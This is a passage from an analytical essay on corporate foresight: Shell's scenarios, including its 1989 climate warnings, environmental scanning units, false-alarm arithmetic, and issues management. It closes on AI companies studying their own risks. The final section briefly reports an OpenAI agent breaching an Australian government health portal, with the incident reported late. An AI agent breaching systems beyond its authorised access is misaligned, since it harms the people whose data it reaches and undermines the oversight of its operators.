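|---|---|---|
| January 1976 | Nuclear power would approach half of electricity generation by 1990, though it might disappoint | It supplied less than a fifth of the world's electricity in 1990 |
| January 1977 | Solar panels would become much cheaper, but would not have a major impact before the first few decades of the next century | Panels became far cheaper, and solar power grew quickly only after about 2010 |
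| June 1978 | A coup or similar "accident" might occur in Saudi Arabia or Iran | A revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran in early 1979, and oil prices soared |
| November 1979 | Oil prices would rise sharply, fall, then partly recover | Prices rose, collapsed from the end of 1985 and began to recover in late 1986 |

The forecast about solar power was remarkably good, but the one about Iran is less convincing. Shell says its scenarios helped it anticipate the oil shock of 1979, but Jefferson, who began to suspect in 1976 that the Shah would fall, says only one other member of the scenario team agreed with him. A brief mention of a possible coup in one of two countries would have given a manager little reason to prepare for a revolution in Iran.

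Jefferson is not a neutral judge, since in his account he is often right when Wack and Newland are wrong. His memory also sometimes fails him. He remembers colleagues in the 1970s being mindful of *Our Common Future*, a United Nations report published in 1987. His examples are also a selection, and a fair assessment would have to cover all of Shell's scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers counted 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates at Shell between 1971 and 2013, and most rounds contained several stories, so some were bound to come true.

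Jefferson is more convincing about how the scenarios affected decisions. He says they had a major influence on Shell's refining and chemicals businesses, mainly by curbing "ill-founded optimism" about heavy investment. In 1975, for example, Shell's chemicals planners were considering a large expansion because sales had picked up. Jefferson persuaded them that customers were only restocking and that the market had not recovered. If scenarios made Shell richer, they may have done so through many decisions not to invest, which leave few records and seldom make interesting stories.

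This influence varied over time. Wilkinson and Kupers say that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and that Shell came close to ending scenario planning at least three times. Wack's team had warned that the producing countries would take control of their oil, but foresight could not protect Shell when they did. Shell's share of the world's oil and gas production fell from 10 per cent before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2 per cent by 2013.

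### The climate scenarios of 1989

In October 1989, Shell's planners completed two confidential scenarios for the period to 2010. In "Global Mercantilism", countries put their economic interests first, and greenhouse gas emissions stay high. In "Sustainable World", environmental concerns come first, energy companies grow slowly, and the industry rebuilds itself around cleaner fuels.

*Lost Decade*, an investigation by the climate news site DeSmog, quotes the planners as writing that "civilisation could prove a fragile thing" under Global Mercantilism. In this scenario, the world would eventually warm by "considerably more" than 1.5 degrees Celsius, and many plants and animals would be unable to move or adapt. Rich countries might hold back the rising sea, but poor ones could not afford to. Huge numbers of refugees would cross borders, and many conflicts would break out.

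Shell's planners were right about the direction of the climate. Emissions kept growing, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century. Climate refugees have so far crossed borders in much smaller numbers than the planners described. The planners also imagined Chinese refugees pushing into the Soviet Union, which broke up two years later. That is hard to reconcile with Shell's claim that its scenarios helped it to anticipate the Soviet collapse.

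Shell did not change course as such a warning might seem to demand. DeSmog reports that in the 1990s and 2000s Shell belonged to lobby groups, including the Global Climate Coalition, that promoted climate denial and obstructed action. Ben Franta, a climate litigation researcher at Oxford, told DeSmog that Shell had "systematically downplayed the problem to the public" while promoting fossil fuels. Franta was commenting on 201 documents, many from the 1970s and early 1980s, and not just on the 1989 scenarios. Shell's reply, which answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of inaction, was that it had no unique knowledge of climate change and had published its position in annual reports and elsewhere for more than thirty years.

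Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work for Shell, offer a partial defence of the scenarios. In the mid-1980s Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, told the scenario team to consider how concerns about sustainability would affect the energy business. Wilkinson and Kupers say that this work gradually shaped opinion inside the company, and that in 1998 Shell became one of the first big energy companies to acknowledge the challenge of climate change. So the scenarios had some effect, but Shell's acknowledgement was a modest response, and it came nine years after its planners had warned that civilisation could collapse.

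Part of the explanation may be who stood to lose. A Shell manager who ignored the 1972 warning risked building refineries that the company could not use. Most of the harm described in 1989 would fall on other people, decades later, while preventing it would mean selling less oil and coal. Shell could also argue that its competitors would sell more if it cut production alone, but that is a reason to want rules that bind every company, so it cannot excuse lobbying against them.

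The scenario format may have made the warning easier to set aside. The planners presented Global Mercantilism beside a more hopeful scenario and described both as possible, so nobody at Shell had to say which one they expected.

### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Scenario planning became popular long before anyone tested it properly. In 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students as subjects.

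Two of these experiments measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have done the same after simply thinking about the questions for longer. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had read scenarios were more confident than those in a control group. The MBA students knew something about their business questions, which may explain part of the difference.

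In 2013, Meissner and Wulf tested whether using scenarios reduces framing bias. This is the tendency to change your answer when the same choice is described differently, for example as a 90 per cent chance of success instead of a 10 per cent chance of failure. Students who used scenarios showed less of this bias. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

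Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts, including transport executives and government planners, who were advising American agencies on investments in roads, railways and ports. The experts first said which projects they would support over the next thirty years and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. At a one-day workshop, the experts spent the morning discussing their scenario and judging how useful each project would be in it. In the afternoon they heard from the other groups, then answered the original questions again.

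At one state transport department, the researchers collected 343 pairs of experts' judgements from before and after a scenario workshop. The experts changed 55 per cent of them, but their overall confidence stayed much the same. They were "highly certain" in 158 cases before the workshop and 157 after it. At an ocean port, experts changed 69 per cent of 285 judgements, but their average confidence was about 81 per cent both times.

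Experts came to favour a project if it did well in the scenario they had studied, and turned against it if it did badly. There was no control group that went without scenarios, but experts were assigned their scenarios at random, so it is hard to explain this pattern by anything other than the scenarios themselves. It is encouraging that people take scenarios seriously, but this also means that whoever writes the scenarios can steer their decisions. It is therefore important to show people a varied set, as the researchers did in the afternoon.

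None of these results shows whether scenarios make people more accurate. Becoming less confident is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. Suppose a manager gives ranges that she thinks each have a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer. If only half of them do, she should widen them. If nine out of ten already do, wider ranges would only make her forecasts less useful. To tell the difference, researchers have to wait and compare the forecasts with events, which is rarely practical when the forecasts look thirty or fifty years ahead.

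### Do companies with foresight make more money?

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on their capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that success could instead lead companies to use scenario planning, because a strong company can more easily spare the time for it.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to deal with this problem by measuring foresight first and results seven years later. In autumn 2008 they invited 467 companies to take a survey, and 135 responded. They discarded 52 incomplete or inconsistent replies, which left 83 companies, all European multinationals with annual revenues above €100 million. They then looked at each company's profits in 2015 and how much its market value had grown since 2008.

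The researchers compared how much foresight each company had with how much it needed, since a company in a stable industry may need very little. To measure need, they scored the complexity and volatility of the company's surroundings from one to four and used the higher score. To measure foresight, they scored how well the company noticed changes, worked out what they meant and experimented with responses, and used the lowest score.

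Rohrbeck and Kum use the example of a carmaker facing the arrival of electric cars. It has few competitors, so complexity scores one, but the technology is changing unpredictably, so volatility scores four. Its need for foresight is the higher of the two, four. If it scored four for noticing changes, three for interpreting them and two for experimenting, its foresight would be the lowest of the three, two, and Rohrbeck and Kum would classify it as "in danger". With averages, its need would be 2.5 and its foresight 3, and it would look well prepared. Their rules are reasonable, since noticing a change is of little use to a company that never responds to it, but a company's classification can depend heavily on how the scores are combined.

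The companies whose foresight matched their need outperformed the average. Fergnani and Woeffray present the 200 per cent figure for their market capitalisation as a difference in size, but Rohrbeck and Kum measured growth. If the average company's value grew by 10 per cent and another's by 30 per cent, the second company's growth would be 200 per cent higher. If both had started at the same value, the second would end up worth only about 18 per cent more.

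The sample is also small for such large claims. Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a press release about the study, says that only one company in five prepares strategically for the future. If that was true of these 83 companies, the headline figures describe about seventeen of them. The researchers took their starting values during a financial crisis, when share prices were falling, so some companies may have grown quickly afterwards mainly because the crisis had hit them hard. Because every company in the sample already practised some foresight, the results cannot show how any of them would have done without it.

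Profits in 2015 could not have caused good foresight in 2008, but good management could have caused both. Fergnani and Woeffray mention a carmaker in the study that led its industry in car-sharing and hybrid engines. It had built foresight into its strategy and research, but it also worked closely with start-ups, which may have helped it develop those products regardless of what its planners foresaw.

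An investor could use a reliable correlation between foresight teams and profits to pick successful companies without knowing what causes it. But a chief executive deciding whether to set up a foresight team needs to know whether it would increase profits, and a correlation cannot establish that.

Shell's own records might provide a better test, because some of its decision centres acted on the 1972 warning and others did not. A historian could compare what each group built, sold and cancelled before the embargo, then check which group lost less money afterwards. The comparison would be imperfect, because the centres that acted may also have had better managers. But all the centres had the same owner and faced the same oil shock, so they were far more alike than a carmaker and a bank.

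## How did companies scan for early warnings, and why did many scanning units fail?

Shell's planners anticipated the oil crisis by studying a market the company already knew well. But a company can also be hurt by a change that nobody had thought to study, such as a new kind of household or a new idea of fairness. From the late 1960s, large American companies and their trade associations set up systems to look for such changes. By the 1980s, researchers were asking whether anyone used the results.

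### Aguilar's four modes of scanning

The business scholar Francis Aguilar named this activity in his doctoral research, which he published in 1967 as *Scanning the Business Environment*. He defined scanning as acquiring information about events and relationships outside a company that would help its top managers plan its future (quoted in Hearn, Clugston and Heydinger, 1993, *Five Years of Strategic Environmental Assessment Efforts at a Research University*). Aguilar found that managers had asked for most of the information they got from inside their companies, but that most outside information reached them without their asking. What they knew about the outside world therefore depended partly on who happened to talk to them.

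Aguilar described four modes of scanning, and the baker could use all of them. In undirected viewing, she reads the local paper with nothing particular in mind. In conditioned viewing, she already worries about office attendance, so she notices when a customer mentions working from home, but she doesn't go looking for such remarks. In informal search, she asks a few regulars about their plans. In formal search, she follows a procedure, such as counting her customers every day and reading every planning notice.

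Aguilar wanted companies to do more formal search without giving up undirected viewing. A formal search finds only the kind of thing it was designed to find. The baker's daily count would show her that Monday trade was falling, but she might learn about the coffee chain only from an article she had no reason to read.

Choo's *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning* (2001) describes how in 1984 the management scholars Richard Daft and Karl Weick built on Aguilar's work. One of the modes in their model was "enacting", in which an organisation learns by doing something and watching what happens. The baker could open on three Sundays to see who came, which she couldn't learn by reading.

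### Ansoff's weak signals

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. People had blamed a lack of such systems when earlier surprises hurt large companies. Ansoff thought the systems needed fairly precise information, which often arrived when little time remained to act.

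Ansoff therefore asked what a company could do with vaguer information. He distinguished five levels of knowledge, which Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, summarise. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary life insurer in the late 1960s:

| Level | What managers know | The life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something threatens the company or offers it an opportunity | Fewer young couples are buying policies, and nobody knows why |
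| 2 | Where the change is coming from | More women have jobs, and more couples live together unmarried |
| 3 | What the effects will be, how large and when | Sales of the family policy will fall by a fifth within five years |
| 4 | What the company could do | It could design policies for working women |
| 5 | How the response is likely to turn out | It can estimate what the new policies would earn |

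A weak signal is information at the first or second level. Ansoff advised companies to respond in proportion to what they knew. A company should first learn more about the change and its own ability to cope. It should become more flexible as the signal becomes clearer, and act directly only once it understands the threat and its options. The insurer might begin by comparing sales across age groups, which takes a clerk a few days. At the second level, it could put off printing a ten-year supply of brochures about husbands and wives, but it would wait until later to design a new policy.

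The argument for starting early is that responses take time to prepare. Suppose the insurer needs three years to design a policy, get regulators' approval and train its agents. If sales will fall in five years and managers spend three of them waiting for good figures, the new policy will arrive a year late. According to Mankelwicz and Kitahara, Ansoff thought managers' main failing was searching too little and too late, rather than missing weak signals. In *Strategic issue management* (1980), Ansoff proposed that companies respond to such signals as they arrive instead of holding them for the next round of planning. Otherwise, if a company plans once a year, a warning that comes a month after the plan is finished will wait eleven months.

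Weak signals are hard to recognise when they first appear. Ansoff borrowed the idea from communications engineering, where a receiver can separate a message from noise because engineers know what kind of message to expect. Managers don't know what to expect, so they may not be able to tell whether a fall in sales to young couples is the first sign of a social revolution or just a bad quarter. Stories about missed signals make the task look easier than it is because they are told after the outcome is known.

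### Two scanning systems at work

American life insurers had been selling policies to married couples with children, and the growing numbers of working women and unmarried couples caught them by surprise. In response, their trade body set up the Trend Analysis Program. *Futurism* (Kraegel, Anderson and colleagues, 1979) records a session in which the program's director, Ronna Klingenberg, explained how it worked to actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices.

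The program began with volunteer life insurance executives, who each regularly read one of more than a hundred publications, ranging from the *Harvard Business Review* to the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones*. When volunteers found an article that suggested a social change of long-term concern to insurers, they wrote a summary, added a comment on why it might matter and sent both to Klingenberg.

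Every two months, a committee of the trade body's staff went through the summaries. Two or three articles together could reveal a trend that none showed alone, and the committee also tried to judge how fast each trend was growing or fading. Three times a year, twelve senior officers from the member companies reviewed the committee's minutes and chose subjects for reports. The program published two or three reports a year, each with a long section on what the subject could mean for insurers, and sent them to executives.

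If an article just missed one committee meeting, the committee wouldn't discuss it for two months, and senior officers might not see the minutes for another four. A six-month delay is reasonable for a change in family life but would be far too long for a bill already before Congress.

Klingenberg said such a system was valuable for exploring alternatives, not for prediction. She still credited it with several early warnings, including one about the "attack on risk classification", meaning objections to insurers sorting people into groups and charging them different prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court had ruled in the Manhart case that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan because women live longer on average. At the session where Klingenberg spoke, the actuary John Bragg said his profession was "stunned" by the reasoning in that decision. One remark is slim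 evidence, but it suggests the warning had not reached, or had not convinced, some of the people who most needed it.

Bragg also urged actuaries to think about a "standard" future and its "canonical variations", which were Herman Kahn's terms. These distinctive terms are good evidence that Kahn's ideas had reached the insurance industry by 1979. Unlike Shell, Bragg wanted to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

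SRI, the Californian institute that had helped develop scenario planning, sold scanning as a service. In late 1981 it let a reporter watch one of its monthly trend meetings for the first time. According to Moritz, in *Researchers at SRI look for society's newest trends*, field staff searched magazines, newspapers and scholarly journals. A week before the meeting, they sent summaries of 88 articles to the group, eighteen professionals from fields such as chemistry, energy and urban planning. The subjects included a German airline that had replaced some flights with trains and the effect of radiation from nuclear plants on a species of flower.

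At the meeting, an office assistant asked what Langmuir-Blodgett films were. A chemical engineer said they were thin layers of organic matter that might one day turn sunlight into electricity, and a colleague added that they were still too expensive for most industrial uses. The item had puzzled most of the room, but the manager of the scanning service remembered others like it and said the group kept hearing about exotic materials. That made it part of a possible trend, and a consultant asked whether SRI should do more research on such materials.

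SRI summarised these discussions in *Scan*, an eight-page report published every two months. About 475 companies each paid $12,000 a year for the service that included *Scan*, or $5.7 million a year in total, but Moritz reported that clients often found the topics banal or irrelevant. Some irrelevance was hard to avoid because SRI sent the same report to hundreds of companies with different concerns.

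SRI's claimed successes included spotting the growth of home health care early. In the spring of 1980, its group also discussed America's turn to the political right and the rise of religious fundamentalism. That was some months before Ronald Reagan won the presidency, but he was already the leading Republican candidate, and Bragg had described the "absolutely amazing growth" of evangelical Christianity to the actuaries the year before. A busy executive might still have found SRI's summary useful, even though little in it was new.

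### How common scanning was, and whether it paid

*Spontaneous Environmental Scanning* (Hamrefors, 1999) describes two surveys. In 1983, Diffenbach reported that 73 per cent of 90 companies from the Fortune 500 list of the largest American firms did organised scanning. In 1985, Roy and Chung found early warning systems at 52 of the 250 largest firms and judged that almost half had led to action.

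These figures look inconsistent, because 52 out of 250 is 21 per cent. The surveys probably counted different things, since a company can assign people to read the press without having anything it would call an early warning system. Roy and Chung's result implies that only about one large company in ten had a system that led to action, and we don't know whether the action did any good.

In *Environmental Assessment* (1984), Klein and Linneman expected corporate scanning to grow rapidly. Hamrefors concluded in 1999 that more companies were setting up scanning units, but that some used them much more often than others.

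Choo reviewed studies that linked scanning to success. In one, Newgren and colleagues compared 28 American companies that scanned with 22 that did not, and found that the scanners performed better from 1975 to 1980. They measured performance by the ratio of share price to earnings, adjusted for industry. That ratio mainly reflects investors' expectations of a company, and it can rise because earnings have fallen. In another study, Miller and Friesen examined 81 cases of successful and failing businesses. A factor they called intelligence and rationality separated the two groups perfectly, but it combined scanning with seven other qualities, including good communication and industry experience.

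A study of more than 600 American hospitals came closer to showing how scanning might help. Subramanian and colleagues found that hospitals with sophisticated scanning had better occupancy rates and spending per bed, and were good at using what they learned in their planning. As with the studies of foresight and profits, good management could explain both the scanning and the results. Choo warned that scanning could not ensure good performance unless a company used the information in its strategy.

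### Why units failed

Lenz and Engledow (1986), in *Environmental analysis units and strategic decision‐making*, studied ten companies with a reputation for leading the field. Even these companies were still trying out different ways to organise their units, and units without close ties to strategic planning were vulnerable. Charles Stubbart had also found scanning units fragile in a 1982 follow-up. Klein and Linneman found that companies with successful scanning were committed to formal planning, which supports the explanation that weak ties to planning made units vulnerable.

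A planning department can tell scanners what it needs to know for its decisions. Without that connection, scanners have to guess. In a second 1986 paper, *Environmental analysis*, Lenz and Engledow found little agreement about what a company's "environment" was or how to organise its study. A unit told to watch everything outside the company can always find something to report, but it will struggle to show that anyone needed the report.

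Executives may also prefer to hear news from people they know. Choo found that managers favoured personal sources over formal ones, especially for news about their markets. An executive who heard about a competitor's plans from a customer last week has little reason to wait for a bulletin that comes out every two months.

Hearn and colleagues studied a scanning effort at the University of Minnesota, where all three worked, and followed it for longer than most researchers do. It began as a voluntary project directed from the office of the academic vice president. Between 1983 and 1988 it grew less centralised and never became established. They blamed the university's structure and culture, the lack of a powerful champion and a "policy vacuum" around the work. Scanning also took a lot of effort, and it was unclear how it served the university's basic mission. Companies have more central control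 than universities, whose departments largely follow developments in their own fields, but a corporate unit can easily lack a champion, or lose one when an executive leaves.

Hamrefors, who had worked as a consultant on scanning units, found that a new unit caused conflict or even paralysis in some companies but "made wonders" in others. Several organisations that had no interest in having a unit were good at noticing change. He thought Japanese companies found it easier to fit scanning into their ordinary work. Their information departments traded information with those of other firms in committees, and because each firm judged the value for itself, all of them could feel they had gained. But Hamrefors also suspected that this exchange made the companies see the world in similar ways, which would leave them open to the same surprises.

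Tying scanners closely to planners has a similar drawback. People usually search for information about a problem they already have, so a unit that answers only the planners' questions may miss what the planners have not thought of. A more independent unit can search more widely, but the company may close it before it finds anything.

In *Designs for Environmental Scanning Systems*, Yasai-Ardekani and Nystrom (1996) used data from more than 100 North American businesses and found that companies with effective scanning had generally matched its design to their circumstances, while companies with ineffective scanning had not. An electricity supplier worried about new regulation, for instance, may need a different system from a toymaker whose customers' tastes change every winter. This suggests that a company could not expect good results simply from copying the life insurers.

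### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a well-designed unit will raise many false alarms if important changes are rare. Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 possible signals in a year, of which only 10 matter. The scanner correctly flags 80 per cent of those, which is 8. The scanner also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 990, which is 99. Executives therefore receive 107 alarms, of which 8 are real:

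8 ÷ (8 + 99) = 0.075, or about 7.5 per cent.

That is about two alarms a week, with a real one roughly every six or seven weeks. If the alarms come in random order, an executive who reads the first ten has a 44 per cent chance of seeing only false alarms. Many people would stop reading at that point, even though the scanner is right about nine signals out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to governments that scan for new risks and to anyone who monitors AI models for rare but dangerous behaviour.

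The scanner could try to avoid false alarms by reporting only changes that most people already accept, but then clients would complain that the reports were banal. Donald Anderson, an actuary whose remarks were read at the 1979 session, described a similar pressure on people who make predictions. He said that someone who predicts a nuclear war that never comes looks like a foolish alarmist, but that no one would "be around to mock" a person who wrongly ruled one out.

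Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, complain that many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies. In the example, an executive who dismissed all 107 alarms would be right 99 times, but would still be making a mistake if the other eight mattered enough. To tell how good its judgement is, a company would have to count the signals it was right to ignore as well as those it later regrets ignoring.

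A second review would help much more than catching more of the real signals. If the scanner found all ten, only about 9 per cent of the alarms would be real. If a committee examined the 107 alarms and was as accurate as the first scanner, it would keep about 6 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones, so nearly 40 per cent of what reached the executives would be real. This is a good argument for the life insurers' system of volunteers, staff and senior officers. However, almost 4 of the 10 important changes would go unreported, instead of 2. The committee would also remove fewer false alarms if its members tended to make the same mistakes as the scanner.

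A company can also look in places where important signals are more common. If 50 of the 1,000 signals mattered, the same scanner would raise 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30 per cent of its alarms would be real. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, which draws on research into 118 companies, supports this approach. It reports that the most vigilant companies stood out for how systematically they decided where to look, rather than for their tools.

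Whether 99 false alarms are too many depends on what the company does about each one. Suppose checking an alarm costs the life insurer $2,000, and catching a real change early saves it $100,000. Checking all 107 alarms would cost $214,000 and save $800,000, even though more than nine in ten are false. If the insurer instead spent $50,000 designing a new policy after every alarm, it would spend $5.35 million to save the same $800,000.

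This is the best argument for Ansoff's graded responses, because a company that knows very little can afford frequent mistakes only if each one is cheap. But false alarms also wear out executives' patience, so the insurer would do better to have a junior analyst make the $2,000 checks and tell senior officers only about the alarms that the checks don't rule out.

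## What was issues management for, and what happens when a company studies its own harms?

In the 1970s, many American executives were particularly worried about signs that the public or the government was turning against something their company did. Issues management is the practice of finding such controversies early and acting on them before they lead to laws or crises.

### Howard Chase's method

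Howard Chase, who had created the public relations departments at General Mills and General Foods, coined the term "issues management" in April 1976. SourceWatch's *Howard Chase (Late PR Professional, Academic)* quotes Teresa Yancey Crane, a founder of the Issue Management Council, on the problem he wanted to solve: executives tended to ask for advice only after a damaging article, a punitive bill or a boycott. With more notice, a company could change its products or policies and often avoid the fight.

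Chase also wanted companies to be "co-equal with the government and citizens" in forming public policy. *Is issue management evolving or progressing towards extinction?* (Jaques, 2012) reports that his early followers thought companies were under attack. Archie Boe, who ran the insurer Allstate, complained of "an unprecedented battering of business".

Suppose that in 1977 a chemist at a paint company reads a small study suggesting that the solvent in the company's new gloss paint damages people's lungs. The textbook chapter *Issues Management and Public Policy* sets out Chase's process for managing such an issue. First, the company identifies the issue. Second, it analyses the issue by asking how good the study is, how many painters use the paint and which union or senator might take up their cause. Third, it chooses a position. It could fight any ban on the solvent, agree to print a warning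 on the can, or replace the solvent and then propose a safety standard that its own paint already meets. Fourth, it acts through its factories, lobbyists or advertising. Practitioners usually add a fifth step, in which the company evaluates whether the action worked.

Practitioners try to act early because they think an issue has a life cycle. Dougall, in an overview for the Institute for Public Relations, gives five stages: early, emerging, current, crisis and dormant. While only the chemist and a few scientists know about the solvent, the company can change the recipe before it prints the cans. Once the painters' union starts asking questions, the company can still negotiate. By the time newspapers are covering the story and legislators are drafting bills, both sides have taken public positions and find it hard to back down. In a crisis, the government may simply ban the paint, and the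 company has to scrap its stock. Many issues never get that far, so companies that act early face the same problem with false alarms as they do when scanning.

The paint company also has the most influence over public opinion before an issue enters public debate. After that, according to the textbook chapter, an organisation loses control of how people define the issue. An early warning therefore gives the company more time to change the paint and to shape what people think of it.

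In 1983 the public relations scholars Ehling and Hesse, whom Jaques quotes, suggested that issues management might be a "pretentious" name for everyday work. Companies had scanned the press and lobbied politicians before 1976, but Chase connected the two in one process and asked top managers to take it as seriously as profit.

### Whose losses count

A company can work on only a few issues at a time, so it has to rank them. Dougall calls probability and impact the two most critical dimensions. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the chance that an issue will affect the company by the size of its impact.

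Say the paint company has three issues: the state may tax paint cans, a crude advertisement may provoke a boycott, and the solvent may damage lungs. The company's scientists think there is a 40 per cent chance that the solvent does. If so, they think there is only a 25 per cent chance that anyone outside the company will trace the illness to the paint. The chance of a scandal is therefore 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent.

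| Issue | Chance it hits the company | Cost to the company if it does | Company's expected loss | Other people's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on cans | 60% | $5 million | $3 million | None (the state gains $3 million) |
| Boycott | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | None (rivals gain about $1 million) |
| Solvent | 10% | $8 million | $0.8 million | $20 million |

The last figure, $20 million, is 40 per cent of the $50 million that a harmful solvent is assumed to cost painters in medical bills and lost wages. The solvent ranks last if the company counts only its own losses, but first by a long way if it counts everyone's. The total losses from the other two issues are then close to zero, because those issues mostly move money from the company to somebody else.

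More elaborate rankings used by practitioners have the same gap. In *Are you sure you're working on the right issues?*, Jaques says that probability and impact are not enough and recommends scoring six criteria. One is impact, which he defines as the potential magnitude "for the organisation". The others are how widely people are concerned, how much coverage the issue gets, whether the company can influence it, how soon it will peak, and whether the company is willing to expose its reputation. None measures how badly other people could be hurt. A harm that nobody outside the company has noticed would score close to zero on both public concern and coverage, even though the company could do most to prevent it at that stage. *Issues Management* (Evans, 2014), a set of seminar slides for the Public Affairs Council, likewise defines issues by their potential to affect an organisation's "license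 to operate".

This is a reasonable way to run a public affairs department, but it becomes dangerous if the company has no other process for deciding what to do about the solvent.

### The record that practitioners cite

Some of the successes that Dougall describes helped the public as well as the company. The builders of the America West Arena in Phoenix worked with disability groups and agreed on a higher standard of access than the law required. McDonald's switched from plastic to paper packaging in 1990, after campaigners had been protesting against its foam boxes for about three years, so Dougall is generous to call the switch anticipatory.

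The case with the most figures is the National Cattlemen's Beef Association's response to BSE, or "mad cow disease", which can kill people who eat infected meat. The association had prepared for years for the disease to arrive, and when the first American case appeared in 2003, it quickly contacted regulators, consumer groups and reporters. By the association's own figures, consumer confidence in American beef rose from 88 per cent just before the case to 93 per cent in 2005, and demand grew by almost 8 per cent in 2004.

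The plan may have prevented a panic, but circumstances also helped. Only one cow was infected, it had come from Canada, and low-carbohydrate diets were at the height of their popularity. The association was less able to reassure foreign governments. Japan, South Korea and many other countries banned American beef, and exports collapsed.

*Strategic Issues Management and Organizational Outcomes* (Heugens, 2003) offers broader evidence from a Dutch survey of how food companies handled the controversy over genetically modified ingredients. Heugens wrote to all 551 affected firms and got 212 usable replies. Managers rated how far their firm involved outside groups in its decisions and how well it developed new skills for dealing with the issue. They also rated its profits, efficiency and reputation. Firms that did more of both activities reported better results. Together, the two activities accounted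 for 22 per cent of the variation in economic benefits and 27 per cent in reputation.

The same managers scored both the activities and the results, so an optimistic manager would have given both higher scores. Heugens acknowledged this and warned against inferring cause and effect from answers collected at one time. The survey also measured only benefits to the firms, so it could not show whether Dutch shoppers got safer food or a fairer hearing.

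The firms built a relationship with the Consumers' League, which had 640,000 members, and so avoided dealing with millions of households directly. Heugens describes the general strategy as one that "neutralizes potentially adversarial external stakeholders" by giving them moderate influence. Critics with some influence over a company may well improve its decisions, but they may also stop criticising it. The survey counted either outcome as a success if the firm did well.

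### The record against environmental rules

In *Public Relations, Issue Management, and the Transformation of American Environmentalism, 1948–1992*, Aronczyk (2018) used archives, trade publications and interviews to trace issue management through four decades of environmental politics. She argues that it became a key strategy for American companies to "define, limit, and control" the concept of the environment, and that public relations firms' influence over environmental policy grew.

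E. Bruce Harrison's career shows how the tactics changed. In the 1960s he worked on the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. The attack failed and helped the environmental movement, according to Energy Humanities' *A Strategic Nature*, an introduction to a later book by Aronczyk and Maria Espinoza. Harrison learned from the failure. In 1973 he founded the first public relations firm to specialise in "green" work, and he organised companies from different industries into coalitions to oppose particular environmental laws.

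Aronczyk's history is good evidence that companies used issues management to oppose regulation, but it is harder to tell how much regulation they prevented. Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, near the end of her period, so the industry's control was far from complete. But a weakened clause or a five-year delay can be worth a great deal to a company, and neither would show up in a list of the laws that passed.

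Chase himself described issues management as a fight, writing in a passage Dougall quotes that it meant choosing "the theater of war, the weapons to be used, and the timing". The Issue Management Council rejects this view, and told the trade magazine ISHN that its members' work is not "spin" or "defensive delay". Jaques points out that governments and campaign groups have also adopted the techniques, though campaigners tend to avoid the name.

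### How the same warning serves both purposes

The paint company shows why good intentions may not be enough. Replacing the solvent would cost $3 million and save the painters an expected $20 million, but it would save the company only $0.8 million. Suppose the company could instead spend $200,000 on lobbyists and friendly experts, who would halve the chance that anyone traces the illness to the paint. That would save the company an expected $400,000 and the painters nothing. Both plans start from the same chemist's memo, but only the second would save the company more than it costs.

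Outsiders can change those figures. If the law made the company compensate the painters whenever someone traced the harm, its expected loss would rise to 10 per cent of $58 million, or $5.8 million, and replacing the solvent would save money. Replacement would also save money, though barely, if the law required the company to publish what its scientists knew. Any real harm would then come to light, so the expected loss would be 40 per cent of $8 million, or $3.2 million. A company that uses its early knowledge to block such laws therefore avoids a cost and also removes its own reason to fix the product. Shell's planners gave the company a similar early warning about the climate in 1989, and Shell went on to support groups that obstructed action.

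Companies still deserve to be heard. They usually know more than legislators about how their products work, and a rule that ignores their evidence may cost a lot and protect nobody. But outsiders often cannot tell an honest technical objection from a self-interested one, because the company holds the data needed to check.

### AI companies and their own risks

AI companies study the dangers of models they sell, often before anyone outside the company can use them. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders.

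Some cases fit the old pattern of a company that knows about a problem before the public does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach, and did not report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. The institute thinks unclear law may partly explain this. But a company that reports an incident is also embarrassed by it, while most of the benefit goes to others who can learn from it.

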